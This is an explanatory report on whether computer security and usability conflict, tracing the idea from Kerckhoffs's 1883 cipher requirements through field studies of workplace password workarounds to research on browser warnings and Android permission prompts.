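# Whether security and usability conflict, and why safeguards that are hard to use fail in practice

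## What the claim says and where it began, 1883 to 1996

Computer security means controlling who may use or change a computer and the information in it. Usability is how effectively, quickly and comfortably particular people can do a particular task with a system. Security designers have long said that security reduces usability, because every extra safeguard slows down authorized users. A rival view is that a safeguard gives little protection if people cannot or will not use it as its designer intended, so usability is part of security.

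On a hospital ward, password-protected computer accounts keep strangers out of patients' records and leave a trail of who did what. Such accounts are a safeguard, meaning any measure whose purpose is to prevent harm through a computer system. But many people share one computer in the course of a day, and each login takes time away from a patient. Theofanos and Pfleeger (2011), in their *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on usable security, describe Anne Adams and Ann Blandford's finding that staff in one UK hospital often stayed logged in all day. This made care faster, but it also let anyone who walked up to the computer use it, and the trail no longer showed who had done what. The staff had found a workaround, a way of getting a task done that avoids a safeguard or makes it ineffective, usually without ill intent. Nobody had broken the password system or found passwords hard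 to type.

### Ciphers for an army in the field

The idea is older than computers. In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that the commanders of an army could go on using among themselves indefinitely:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm.
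3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules.

The second requirement became famous as Kerckhoffs's principle. The sixth was uncontroversial at the time; Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three requirements and disputed only the first three. His opponents argued that orders in war matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that one can always change the key. He answered that a besieged commander's report to the relieving army stays sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He called changing the key at will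 a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on through the mishaps of a long campaign. This was already a usability argument, because he rejected a theoretical protection that he did not expect people in the field to carry out.

General Lewal, a former head of the French staff college, had complained that the French army had always lacked a cipher that was both easy and strong. Kerckhoffs remarked that the army's recent disappointments in Tunisia, and the methods its schools taught, made such a cipher look like the philosopher's stone. He thought most existing systems were weak and the strong ones had equally serious practical drawbacks. But he saw this as a fault of those systems, and insisted that a cipher could meet all his other requirements, including ease of use, and still be unbreakable in practice. He also discussed a cipher in which Russian revolutionaries had shuffled the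 letters of a message twice, and remarked that a more complicated version would stop being practical without becoming much harder to break.

His most dramatic case comes from a General Bardin, whom he cites. According to Bardin, the French army had let its ciphers lapse by 1814, so Napoleon's orders recalling his garrisons went out in plain French, and the enemy captured most of the orders. This is weak evidence because the story is second-hand and does not explain why the ciphers lapsed. A cipher would also not have prevented the enemy from catching the couriers, only from reading the orders they carried.

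Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, judge that digital systems have made the last three requirements largely irrelevant. That is hard to dispute for the telegraph and portability, but doubtful for ease of use, because computers took over the enciphering and left people to look after the keys. Davis (1996), in *Compliance Defects in Public-Key Cryptography*, gave the name "compliance defect" to a rule of operation that is both difficult to follow and impossible to enforce. He described five in public-key cryptography, where each person has one key to publish and one to keep private. Users must check rigorously that other people's published keys are genuine and must guard their own private keys. Both jobs are hard to do well, and no central body makes anyone do them.

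### Psychological acceptability

The computer version of the sixth requirement came out of Multics, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let many people share one machine. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) listed five design principles, the last of which was an interface so natural, easy and simple that users would apply the protection mechanisms "routinely and automatically". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) expanded the list to eight and called this principle psychological acceptability. It added that users should apply the mechanisms correctly as well as routinely, and that the closer the mechanisms come to users' own mental picture of what they want to protect, the fewer mistakes they will make. If users have to translate that picture into a very different language, they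 will make errors.

The second part matters because a safeguard can be easy to operate and still mislead, as an early version of Multics had shown. Each file had an access control list, which named the people who could read or change it. Each directory also had a common list, which the system treated as an appendix to the list of every file inside. One change to the common list could therefore affect each file differently, and users often made mistakes. The designers replaced this scheme with a cruder one in which each new file received its own copy of a standard list. Saltzer concluded that the confusion from extra generality can outweigh its benefits.

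He had also noticed that when a single administrator must make every decision about access, that person becomes a bottleneck and users get into the habit of working around him. An earlier system at the same institute had lacked features for sharing work properly, so its users borrowed one another's passwords. Multics therefore gave users fewer reasons to borrow them. Its designers also had the terminal hide the password as the user typed it, partly to spare users the embarrassment of shielding it from a boss looking over their shoulder.

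A footnote in the same paper estimates how long it would take to guess a password. Multics offered users a random but pronounceable password of eight characters, which Saltzer put at about 30 bits of information, or roughly a billion guesses. An attacker with 100 computer-driven terminals, each making a guess every hundredth of a second, would need about a day. Fully random characters would multiply that time by several orders of magnitude. But people might resist passwords they could not remember, or write them down, and that "might act to wipe out the gain". Saltzer had no measurements to test this. The 1975 paper had none either, and its eight principles came from experience. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a second look.

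Few designers took that second look. Smith (2012) reviewed the eight principles and found that several had become staples, but that psychological acceptability was an excellent goal "honored more in breach than observance" and often outweighed by cost concerns. He preferred the wording of a 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek, which replaced it with "least astonishment". The new wording is clearer, but a safeguard can satisfy it and still fail the old demand for ease of use. Smith observes that passwords, for example, no longer astonish people but still bother them.

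### User-centred security

By the mid-1990s the web had put computers in front of people with no training in security. In *User-Centered Security* (1996), Zurko and Simon proposed the title as a term for security models, mechanisms and software that have usability as a primary motivation or goal. They distinguished three kinds of work: running ordinary usability tests on secure systems, adding security to systems that are already easy to use, and starting the design from what users need. They expected the most from the third.

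They also had an explanation for why people thought the two goals were "innately in conflict". Most research on secure systems had military roots. Armies select and train people to follow procedures exactly, however onerous, so early designers felt little pressure to make their systems pleasant to use. On this account, the conflict arose partly because the first users happened to be military.

Their best example against it concerns default settings. On the Unix operating system, users could set a default for who could read their new files, which applied for the whole working session. Someone who moved from public files to private ones was unlikely to remember to tighten the setting. Multics attached the default to the directory instead. Files in a private directory therefore started out private, so they were better protected and users had less to remember.

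There was little other evidence. Zurko and Simon found only two published studies since 1985 that applied usability methods to secure systems. In one, users of a secure system kept making the same pattern of errors as they gained experience, which suggests that practice may not make up for a bad interface. In the other, a team set usability targets for a security application and met them through mock-ups and repeated testing. Zurko and Simon's own prototype, a tool for writing rules about who may see what, had mixed results. The rules depended on where a file sat in the directory tree, and it was hard to tell which ones applied to a given file. Their conclusion that people will misuse confusing mechanisms is therefore a generalisation from cases, much as Saltzer's was.

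### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Usability is part of security" can mean at least three things.

- Claim A: a safeguard that is hard to use protects less than its specification indicates.
- Claim B: such a safeguard can protect less than an easier one that is weaker on paper.
- Claim C: security and usability do not conflict at all.

Claim A is modest, and every author above would accept it. Claim B depends on how much strength the designer gives up and how much correct use this gains in return. Saltzer's footnote is an early guess at that comparison. Claim C is much stronger, and neither A nor B implies it, although some later writers have called the trade-off a myth.

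Multics does not fit claim C well. Its designers at first had the system warn a user who added a nonexistent person to an access list. The warning helped users catch typing errors, but it also let anyone find out who had an account by adding names and watching for the warning, so the designers removed it. In another case they chose convenience over security and let a user grant access to a whole project "except Smith", because they thought listing every other member was too clumsy. They did this although Saltzer's principles favoured listing who is allowed access over listing who is excluded, because mistakes in an exclusion go unnoticed. Zurko and Simon did not hold claim C either. They granted that some aspects of security are difficult to make easy. One example is the rule that a user should hold only the privileges needed for the task at hand, which is hard to apply because people switch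 between several half-finished tasks.

A small formula helps to keep the claims apart. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented:

protection = *s* × *u*

Here *s* is the share of attacks that the safeguard stops when people use it as intended, and *u* is the share of cases in which they do. Suppose a strict safeguard stops 99 percent of attacks but people use it properly in only half of cases. Protection is then 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50. A laxer safeguard that stops 90 percent of attacks, and that people use properly in 90 percent of cases, gives much more protection, at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

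Claim A is only that protection falls below *s* whenever *u* is below 1. Claim B holds when the easier safeguard gains proportionally more in use than it loses in strength. It holds in the example, where use rises by a factor of 1.8 and strength falls by a factor of 1.1. But the strict safeguard would protect better if people used it properly in more than about 82 percent of cases, so claim B is true in some cases and false in others, and only measurement can settle which. Claim C would be true only if a designer never had to give up any *s* to gain *u*.

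Workarounds can also create risks that were not there before, such as a password on a note under the keyboard. To allow for this, subtract a second term:

protection = *s* × *u* − *r* × (1 − *u*)

where *r* is the new harm in the cases where people get round the safeguard, on the same scale as the attacks stopped. With *r* at 0.2 the strict safeguard drops to about 0.40 and the laxer one only to 0.79. The total can even go below zero. If people use the strict safeguard properly in one case out of ten, any *r* above 0.11 makes it worse than having none.

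The multiplication assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. An attacker who can search for an unlocked machine will do better than the formula predicts. A designer can raise *u* by removing the user from the procedure entirely. *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* recommends automating security for this reason, with the caveat that some human judgment will always be needed, for instance when someone has to review data before sending it.

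### Cannot, will not, does not look

A low *u* can have different causes. Sometimes people cannot operate the safeguard. Theofanos and Pfleeger describe a handheld fingerprint reader for identifying suspects, which local police forces were trying out. To log in, an officer needed a user ID, a password and his own fingerprint. The keyboard was tiny, the device came without a stylus, and the screen showed an asterisk for each character, so officers could not see their typing errors. They often needed three or four attempts, and most stopped using the device in the field.

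Nobody bypassed that login, and the records behind it were no less safe. But the officers lost the identity check they had wanted the device for. The formula above covers only attacks, so it leaves out this loss. Saltzer and Schroeder classed it as a security violation when an intruder prevents authorised people from using a system, and here the login had the same effect without an intruder.

The hospital staff, by contrast, knew how to log out but chose not to. A faster way to switch users might help them, but a clearer screen would not.

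In other cases the person completes every step without paying attention. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which is meant to allow for human judgment about whether the access is needed. A user who clicks through without thinking has followed the rule without making that judgment. This is the hardest of the three failures to detect, because the system's records look the same whether or not the user thought about the decision. Failed logins leave error messages, and a session that lasts all day looks odd to anyone who checks.

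## Why employees work around safeguards: field studies, 1999 to 2015

By 1996 several authors had argued that hard-to-use safeguards fail, but almost nobody had studied what people do with them at work. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), a study by two researchers at University College London, began because a company was worried about the rising cost of resetting its employees' passwords. Adams and Sasse collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from that company and the rest from organisations around the world, and interviewed 30 people at the company and at a construction firm. In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse later identified the company that prompted the study as BT, the British telecoms group.

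Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down in some form. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anything from 50 to 100 percent. Half of the respondents also used families of related passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3, and moved to the next one when the system demanded a change. Similar items interfere with one another in memory, so people mixed these passwords up and wrote them down too.

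Adams and Sasse blamed the security mechanisms for such behaviour, while security departments put it down to carelessness. The best evidence for Adams and Sasse's explanation is that the two workforces wanted opposite things. The technology company gave each person an individual password for teamwork, and its staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm's staff wanted individual passwords, because the firm used group passwords even for personal information such as email. A mismatch between the rules and the work explains both preferences, while laziness does not. The construction firm's staff could also see threats around them, and they looked after their own passwords very well.

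Nobody had told most of these employees how attacks work. One thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. Security departments kept such knowledge to themselves because they believed secrecy made the system safer. When the departments found employees breaking the rules, they made the rules stricter, which demanded more effort and led to more workarounds.

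Adams and Sasse make a good case against the security mechanism, but it is less clear-cut than their article's title suggests. One interviewee admitted that he used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that they would be blamed if anything went wrong. Redesigning the password screen would not have stopped him. Employees also have an interest in blaming the rule. Adams and Sasse thought their research had clearly identified the cause, but showing that would require changing the rule and observing whether employees behaved differently.

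BT's security staff blamed the rise in password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", whom they defined as people needing six or more resets a month. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, examined six months of helpdesk logs and found that other users accounted for 91.7 percent of resets, so the staff's explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that more than 90 percent of users could not cope with passwords, but that does not follow, because the figure is the share of resets, not the share of users who needed one.

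The same researchers surveyed 144 BT employees, who had 16 passwords each on average. Their interviews, and login records from a student coursework system, showed that people hardly ever forgot a password completely. They remembered most of it, or an old one for the same machine, or the right one for a different machine, but the login system rejected all of these.

### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) presents a model based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. In this model, employees put a limited amount of effort, their compliance budget, into security demands before they start to skip them. An employee with 16 passwords therefore judges a seventeenth in light of the effort the others already take.

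An employee faced with a single security demand, such as encrypting a memory stick, weighs the drawbacks of complying against the benefits. Sasse lists physical and mental effort among the drawbacks, along with disruptions to the job such as delay, the chance of failing, and the trouble of picking up the work again. The benefits are the risks avoided. Some are personal, such as a reprimand, and others fall on the employer, such as a financial loss or a damaged reputation. The employee also considers how likely each risk is. All of these are perceptions, and the drawbacks as the employee perceives them matter more than any objective measurement of them.

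The perceived burdens then add up over the day's tasks. Beautement and colleagues found that people tolerate them up to a point, after which compliance declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk will tolerate 20 minutes of security chores a day. Logging in takes 8 minutes, unlocking the screen takes 4, and dealing with expired passwords takes 7, for a total of 19. A new rule about encrypting attachments adds 3 more, which puts the clerk over the limit. The clerk will then drop something, possibly the screen lock rather than the new rule, because the lock is the easiest to skip.

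The formula in the first section assumes that *u*, the share of cases in which people use a safeguard properly, depends only on the safeguard. If the budget model is right, *u* also depends on every other demand the employee faces. A sensible, easy safeguard can fail because a demanding one has used up people's patience, and a usability test of the easy one alone would not reveal this.

An employer can act on each part of the model. It can make compliance less of a burden, for example with single sign-on, where one login opens many systems. It can also attach the safeguard to something people do anyway. In one company, an employee pointed out that nobody could leave papers out in the new wing because it had no fixed desks. Managers can try to move the threshold by changing how staff see the burden and the reasons for it. They can also drop minor demands so that people spend their effort where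 it matters most. Punishment is a weaker option, because watching everyone is expensive and an employer cannot discipline most of its workforce.

The model's weakness is that the budget has no agreed unit. Sasse's slides describe laboratory work on measuring perceived effort as still under way. Without such a measure, one can explain any lapse afterwards by saying that the budget had run out. A fair test would remove one chore and see whether staff got better at an unrelated one. If people judged each demand separately, their performance on the unrelated chore would not change. Interviews cannot test this, so the model is only a plausible account of what employees described.

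### A week of passwords

For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (2010), Inglesant and Sasse asked 32 people at a university and a financial company to record in a diary every time they used a password for about a working week, and then interviewed them. The diaries yielded 982 usable entries.

Both employers required passwords to mix character types and be changed regularly. The university also rejected any new password that resembled one of the previous 12, while the company rejected only exact repeats of the previous nine. Nine of the 15 university participants admitted to writing down their main password, if only for the first few days, but none of the company's participants wrote down their network password. Inglesant and Sasse thought this was clearly because people at the company could make a small change that was easy to remember.

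That may well be right, but 12 of the 17 participants at the company worked in its security team. Security staff are probably less likely to write a password down under any rule, and less likely to admit it. The other five worked in human resources, and at least three of them described very weak passwords, such as the name of an object on the desk followed by a number. So the lenient rule may have stopped people from writing passwords down while leaving weak passwords in place. Diaries can't measure how strong passwords are under different rules, but other researchers later did.

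The diaries also support the idea that the number of times people use a password does not by itself show how burdensome they find it. Staff at the company had to lock their computers whenever they left their desks, and unlocking them accounted for 317 entries, more than any other use. Yet they did not find it much of an interruption, because they were just coming back from a break. At the university, someone who forgot a password could lose two hours while the reset spread to all the systems. One participant kept postponing a compulsory password change for fear of that delay.

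Some insecure practices arose because people were in a hurry and the password policies did not cover what they were doing. To protect a file before sending it, staff picked a random word, perhaps the name on a passing truck, and emailed the password to the recipient. Groups also shared passwords that had stayed the same for years, because telling everybody a new one was too much trouble.

Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, used the same method for one day with 23 employees of a US government organisation. The employees logged in an average of 23 times each and had trouble with about 9 percent of attempts. Many coped by avoiding the system. One refused an official laptop because its encrypted disk would require a second login. Employees who did this could not be reached on business trips, so colleagues waited days for replies. Others checked their email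 from home less often. These employees broke no rule and exposed no data, but the organisation got less work from them.

The organisation gave a few people fingerprint readers to make logging in easier. But the old password remained in place and expired every 90 days. Users who never typed it then had to find the paper it was written on, change the password, write down the new one and register their fingerprint again.

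### Shadow security

These studies mostly sort people into those who follow a rule and those who do not. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) described a third response in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*. In 118 interviews at a large multinational company, they found employees who cared about security but believed they could not follow the official policy, and so made up their own protections. The paper calls this “shadow security” because management usually could not see it.

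In a typical case, an employee needs to move a file but has no encrypted memory stick, so he copies it onto an ordinary one and deletes it after the transfer. He knows this is imperfect, but he has tried to limit the risk. Similarly, 37 participants wrote down passwords for accounts they seldom used and then took steps to protect the paper. One employee carried two laptops because he couldn't do his whole job on either. That takes more work than following an ordinary rule, so laziness is a poor explanation.

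Delays within the company caused many of the workarounds. Thirteen participants described people using colleagues' accounts because access took so long to arrange. One new team member got his access after about four months, when he was close to leaving. In other cases a safeguard stopped people from doing their job, and 43 people said they had found another way. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that the security system wouldn't block it.

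Line managers helped these habits spread. Staff got much of their security guidance from their own teams, yet the three managers among the participants had received no security training. One decided for himself what was appropriate for financial data. Employees who reported problems often felt that nobody listened, including one who had complained that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files.

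Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that a company should study these practices before trying to stop them, because they show where the official safeguard does not fit the work. This is good advice, but the practices do not show that employees' own protections work, which depends on how well the employees understand the threat. For example, deleting a file from a memory stick normally leaves the data recoverable, so an employee who does this may be hardly safer than one who doesn't, but feel much safer.

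### When ignoring advice makes sense

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Herley argued that following most security advice is a bigger burden on ordinary internet users than the harm it could prevent, so they are right to ignore it. He disagreed with the authors discussed so far, who all treat a skipped safeguard as a loss.

One of his calculations goes as follows. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up the mess. The average loss is then:

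0.01 × 10 hours = 0.1 hours, or 360 seconds per user per year

360 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.99 seconds per user per day

Advice against this attack is therefore worth following only if it takes less than about a second a day. If it takes longer, users as a group lose more time following the advice than they would lose to the attack, even if the advice works perfectly.

Herley counted only time in the calculation because, he pointed out, banks bear most of the money losses. US federal rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, even if the customer had written the PIN on the card. He also noted that some advice does nothing against the main threats. A strong password doesn't help if the user types it into a fake website or if malicious software records every keystroke.

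His figures for real losses are less consistent. He quoted a fraud rate of 41 basis points, or 0.41 percent, for the payment company PayPal, but then described it as 0.49 percent. He estimated that the yearly loss per user was worth about one minute's work at the minimum wage. Correcting the error would not justify advice that takes hours, but it does show that his numbers were rough.

Two assumptions matter more. The first is that a second of routine effort is worth the same as a second spent dealing with a theft. Many people buy insurance, which costs them more on average than it pays out, because they prefer a small certain loss to a large uncertain one. The second is that the 1 percent attack rate doesn't depend on what people do. In practice it would reflect the precautions they already take, and it might rise if everyone dropped them. So Herley has a strong case against adding new advice,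 but a weaker one for dropping existing advice.

Herley also left out harm to other people. Inglesant and Sasse replied that his reasoning may suit an online shopper, but a breach at work can expose student records or staff benefit details, causing harm nobody can calculate. The students whose records leak had no say in whether an administrator chose a good password. Herley's own discussion of spam supports their point. He described a campaign of 350 million messages that earned the sender $2,731 in sales. If 1 percent of them reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, the recipients lost 1,944 hours in total. Someone whose neglected home computer sends out such messages bears almost none of that loss.

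So a precaution may not be worth the effort for the person who takes it and still be worthwhile for everyone together. Herley's test adds up costs and benefits over all users, and the total could include harm to bystanders. But the answer would then depend on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, and he complained that reliable data on both were scarce.

His method may be more useful to employers than to individuals, because an employer both pays for the time and bears the loss from a breach. Sasse's slides mention a burden of 30 minutes a day for logging in. Over 220 working days, that is 110 hours. If those hours prevented a 1 percent yearly chance of a breach through that employee, they would be justified only if the loss from a breach exceeded the value of 11,000 hours of work. A leak of a whole university's student records might cost that much, but a leak of the files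 on most laptops would not. Few employers could do this calculation with real numbers because, as Kirlappos and colleagues observed, organisations do not track how much effort their staff put into security.

### When the work cannot wait

Sometimes an employee who follows the rule puts others at risk. Sasse and colleagues gave a mild example from business, in which an employee borrows a colleague's login because a customer wants a price immediately and a password reset takes 15 minutes. The stakes are higher in a hospital, where the person waiting may be seriously ill.

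Koppel, Smith, Blythe and Kothari (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and shadowed clinicians for a study of access to hospital computers, subtitled *You Want My Password or a Dead Patient?* Some hospitals had computers with proximity sensors that logged users out when they walked away, so staff put foam cups over the sensors. Some teams had their most junior member press the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the sessions open. Staff also wrote the door codes for locked emergency supply rooms on the doors, because nobody wanted a colleague to be stuck outside.

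Better training would not change much here, because the clinicians already understood what the lock was for. They judged that delay was the greater danger, and for an emergency supply room they were probably right. But the workaround can also harm patients. If a session stays open, a doctor in a hurry may enter an order in the wrong patient's record. Putting a cup over the sensor defeats the logout rule, which protected against this mistake as well as against snooping.

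### What a workaround does to protection

Workarounds have very different effects, so their number is a poor measure of insecurity.

| Effect on protection | Examples | Who gains an opening |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard stops working | A cup over a sensor; a disguised file extension | Anyone who reaches the machine or sends a file |
| The safeguard gets weaker | name1 becomes name2; an object on the desk plus a number | Someone who guesses well |
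| The risk moves elsewhere | A password on paper; a file password sent by email | Someone who finds the paper or reads the email |
| The audit trail becomes false | A borrowed login | A dishonest insider |
| A home-made safeguard replaces the official one | Deleting a file from an unencrypted stick | Depends on how well the substitute works |
| Protection holds, but work suffers | Refusing a laptop; not checking email from home | Nobody |

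The risk of a workaround depends on the attacker, so an employer has to decide which attackers it fears most before it can say which workaround is worse. Herley thought that a password on paper in a wallet carries no extra risk from an anonymous attacker on the internet, who will never see the wallet. Sasse and colleagues were more worried about people nearby, and gave the example of a spy who works as a cleaner and finds a note under a mouse mat. They preferred to let people use one strong password for several systems, but an attacker who steals that password, even remotely, can then try it everywhere.

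The field studies provide a good deal of evidence about *u* in the earlier formula, but almost none about *r*, the new harm that workarounds create. None of them traced a workaround to an actual attack. The spying cleaner was an illustration, not a case anyone had investigated.

Even the numbers for *u* are uncertain. Kirlappos and colleagues recruited through a company newsletter, with encouragement from the head of security, and interviewed the first volunteers to reply. People with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer, and people with something to hide less likely. The interviewers also asked open questions and did not press for confessions, so while 37 of 118 people mentioned writing passwords down, some of the other 81 may have done so without mentioning it. *Comply or die is dead*, a related analysis of 126 interviews, used a survey of 1,256 employees to confirm that people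 break rules mainly because security seems to conflict with their work. The larger sample makes it less likely that a few unusual volunteers explain the result, but the survey still relies on employees' own explanations.

Diaries help only partly. Inglesant and Sasse had to discard two people's entries as unreliable, and 14 participants recorded passwords that never came up in their interviews. Several of the US government employees found that they had logged in less often than they expected. Their real annoyance with logging in had distorted their sense of how often they did it. Direct observation would be better. Inglesant and Sasse tried it until the financial company decided that having researchers shadow its staff was too commercially sensitive.

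Sasse co-wrote most of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached the same result. Herley and the hospital researchers worked independently of her, and the hospital team observed people at work as well as interviewing them. The other evidence that did not depend on people's own accounts came from BT's helpdesk logs and the login records of 32 students.

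## Warnings that people stop reading, 2009 to 2016

People who click through a warning may barely notice it, unlike the employees in the field studies, who usually knew when they were getting round a safeguard. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 experiment in which 22 people had to tell genuine websites from fakes. On the last site, the browser interrupted them with a security warning. Fifteen quickly clicked through without reading it, even though they knew they should be looking for signs of security. Only one person could later tell the researchers what the warning had said.

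The warning concerned a certificate, a digital document with which a website proves its identity. The browser checks who issued the certificate, which site it names and whether it has expired. If a check fails, an attacker between the user and the website may be posing as the website, but someone may also have misconfigured the server or forgotten to renew the certificate. The browser usually cannot distinguish these cases, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

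Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, studied how people make that decision. In an online survey of 409 people, fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then had 100 people look up information in a laboratory, where most of them clicked through:

| Browser | Bank website | Library website |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
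| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Firefox 3 seems to have done better, but its warning stopped some participants without convincing them of any danger. They found it too complicated to get past and asked to switch browsers.

People were only slightly more careful with the bank than with the library. A well-informed user would be much more careful with the bank, because banks rarely make mistakes with their certificates, so a warning on a bank's website is more likely to mean a real attack. Some participants instead thought an attack on a bank's website was less likely. One felt safe because they were using a Mac, but using a Mac doesn't stop an attacker on the network.

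### One real threat in 10,000 warnings

Attacks are rare, so even a very accurate browser can produce warnings that are almost all false. The browser data in these studies do not show which certificate warnings came from attacks, so the attack rate and the other round numbers in this example are assumptions.

Suppose an attacker interferes with one connection in 10 million, and the browser catches every attack. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on one harmless connection in 1,000. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a safeguard blocks or flags, is then only 0.1 percent. In 10 million connections, the browser will show:

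real warnings: 1

false warnings: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

A user therefore has to read about 10,000 warnings to meet one real threat. If it takes 20 seconds to read a warning and think about it, the total is:

10,000 × 20 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

By Herley's reasoning, that effort is worthwhile only if it saves the user more than 56 hours of trouble.

Most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month, according to *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). At one a month, a user would see 720 warnings in 60 years. If one warning in 10,000 is real, there is about a 7 percent chance that any of those 720 is. About 93 percent of users could therefore click through every warning for their whole lives and never be wrong. The other 7 percent might not learn of their mistake, because someone who reads intercepted email has no reason to tell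 the victim.

Felt and colleagues report that Chrome users made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds, well under the 20 seconds assumed above. At that speed the 10,000 warnings would take about six hours, but two seconds is too short to weigh up an unfamiliar technical problem.

Individual users can differ greatly from the average. In 2011 Syrians saw certificate warnings when their telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. These warnings were real, and dismissing them out of habit, which would have been harmless elsewhere, could expose users' private messages to the government.

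### Permissions on Android phones

Android phones offered a different test, because their warnings were accurate. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and could accept the whole list or cancel. But the list appeared for harmless and harmful apps alike, and about 90 percent of apps requested at least one permission.

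In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at permissions when they last installed an app. People often exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also had the second group install a coupon app and then describe the page they had just passed. Of the 24 participants whose behaviour they could classify, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew about them, and ten did not know the list existed. Three of the people who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped.

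That fits habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that people see often and that rarely matters. One woman stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many did. But three people's memories are weak evidence, and the ten who had never noticed the list could not have become habituated to it.

Reading the list did not help much either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Large category headings misled many of them. Android listed permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls. The researchers also had the wrong answer to one question, which they corrected after discovering that any app could view and delete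 the user's photos without permission.

Only 9 of 25 people interviewed correctly answered whether a familiar app could send text messages without their knowledge. To know that an app cannot send messages, a user has to know that sending them requires a separate permission and see that the app's list leaves it out. Android had 134 permissions, so hardly anyone could work this out.

Still, five of the 25 people gave convincing details of apps they had refused to install because of permissions, although two of the five understood permissions very poorly. The researchers suggested that a few knowledgeable users might protect the rest by writing reviews, which nearly everyone read. They also recommended hiding permissions with no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, and describing possible harm instead of technical resources.

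They advised against letting users approve each permission separately until people understood permissions better. Google had shown all the requests together at installation because it feared that people who saw too many prompts would start approving anything, a problem now known as approval fatigue among users of AI agents. The study found that people dismissed the single list in much the same way.

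### What the browsers recorded

Computer scientists Felten and McGraw had put the pessimistic view of users in a famous line: given a choice between dancing pigs and security, people will pick dancing pigs every time. Akhawe and Felt tested this view on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people going about their normal browsing in 2013. The browsers recorded how often users clicked through:

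| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate: the browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six kinds of warning, so it is false that users ignore all warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which accounted for 16.7 million of the 25.4 million warnings. Although most kinds of warning in Chrome worked well, its users clicked through about 57 percent of the warnings they saw, a figure that weights Chrome's three rates by how often each warning appeared.

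Clicking through a warning is not always a mistake. Malware and phishing warnings were based on a Google list of dangerous sites that was nearly always right, so the ideal click-through rate was close to zero. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, so a user who clicked through one may have been right to. People heeded the accurate warnings more often, as we would expect from the base-rate example.

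Accuracy can't fully explain why people ignored warnings, because both browsers used the same Google list and people still ignored Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt suspected that part of the reason was how the browsers treated a trusted website that had accidentally loaded something from a dangerous one, such as an advertisement. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which users might not believe about a site they knew. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, so its users were safer without having to make a decision.

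When a user accepted a site despite a certificate warning, Firefox remembered the choice by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but continues to another, which they visit nine times. In Firefox they would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome they would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90 percent. Some of the difference between the browsers' click-through rates may therefore come from how often the same decision was counted. Chrome users may also have learned to pay less attention to the warnings because they saw them repeatedly.

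The timing data fit that explanation. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an issuer the browser did not trust. Users clicked through 81.8 percent of the warnings about this error, and made about half of their decisions within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through only 57.4 percent of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and made about half of those decisions within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. But a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so people may have decided quickly because they recognised the site. The study did not measure repeat visits.

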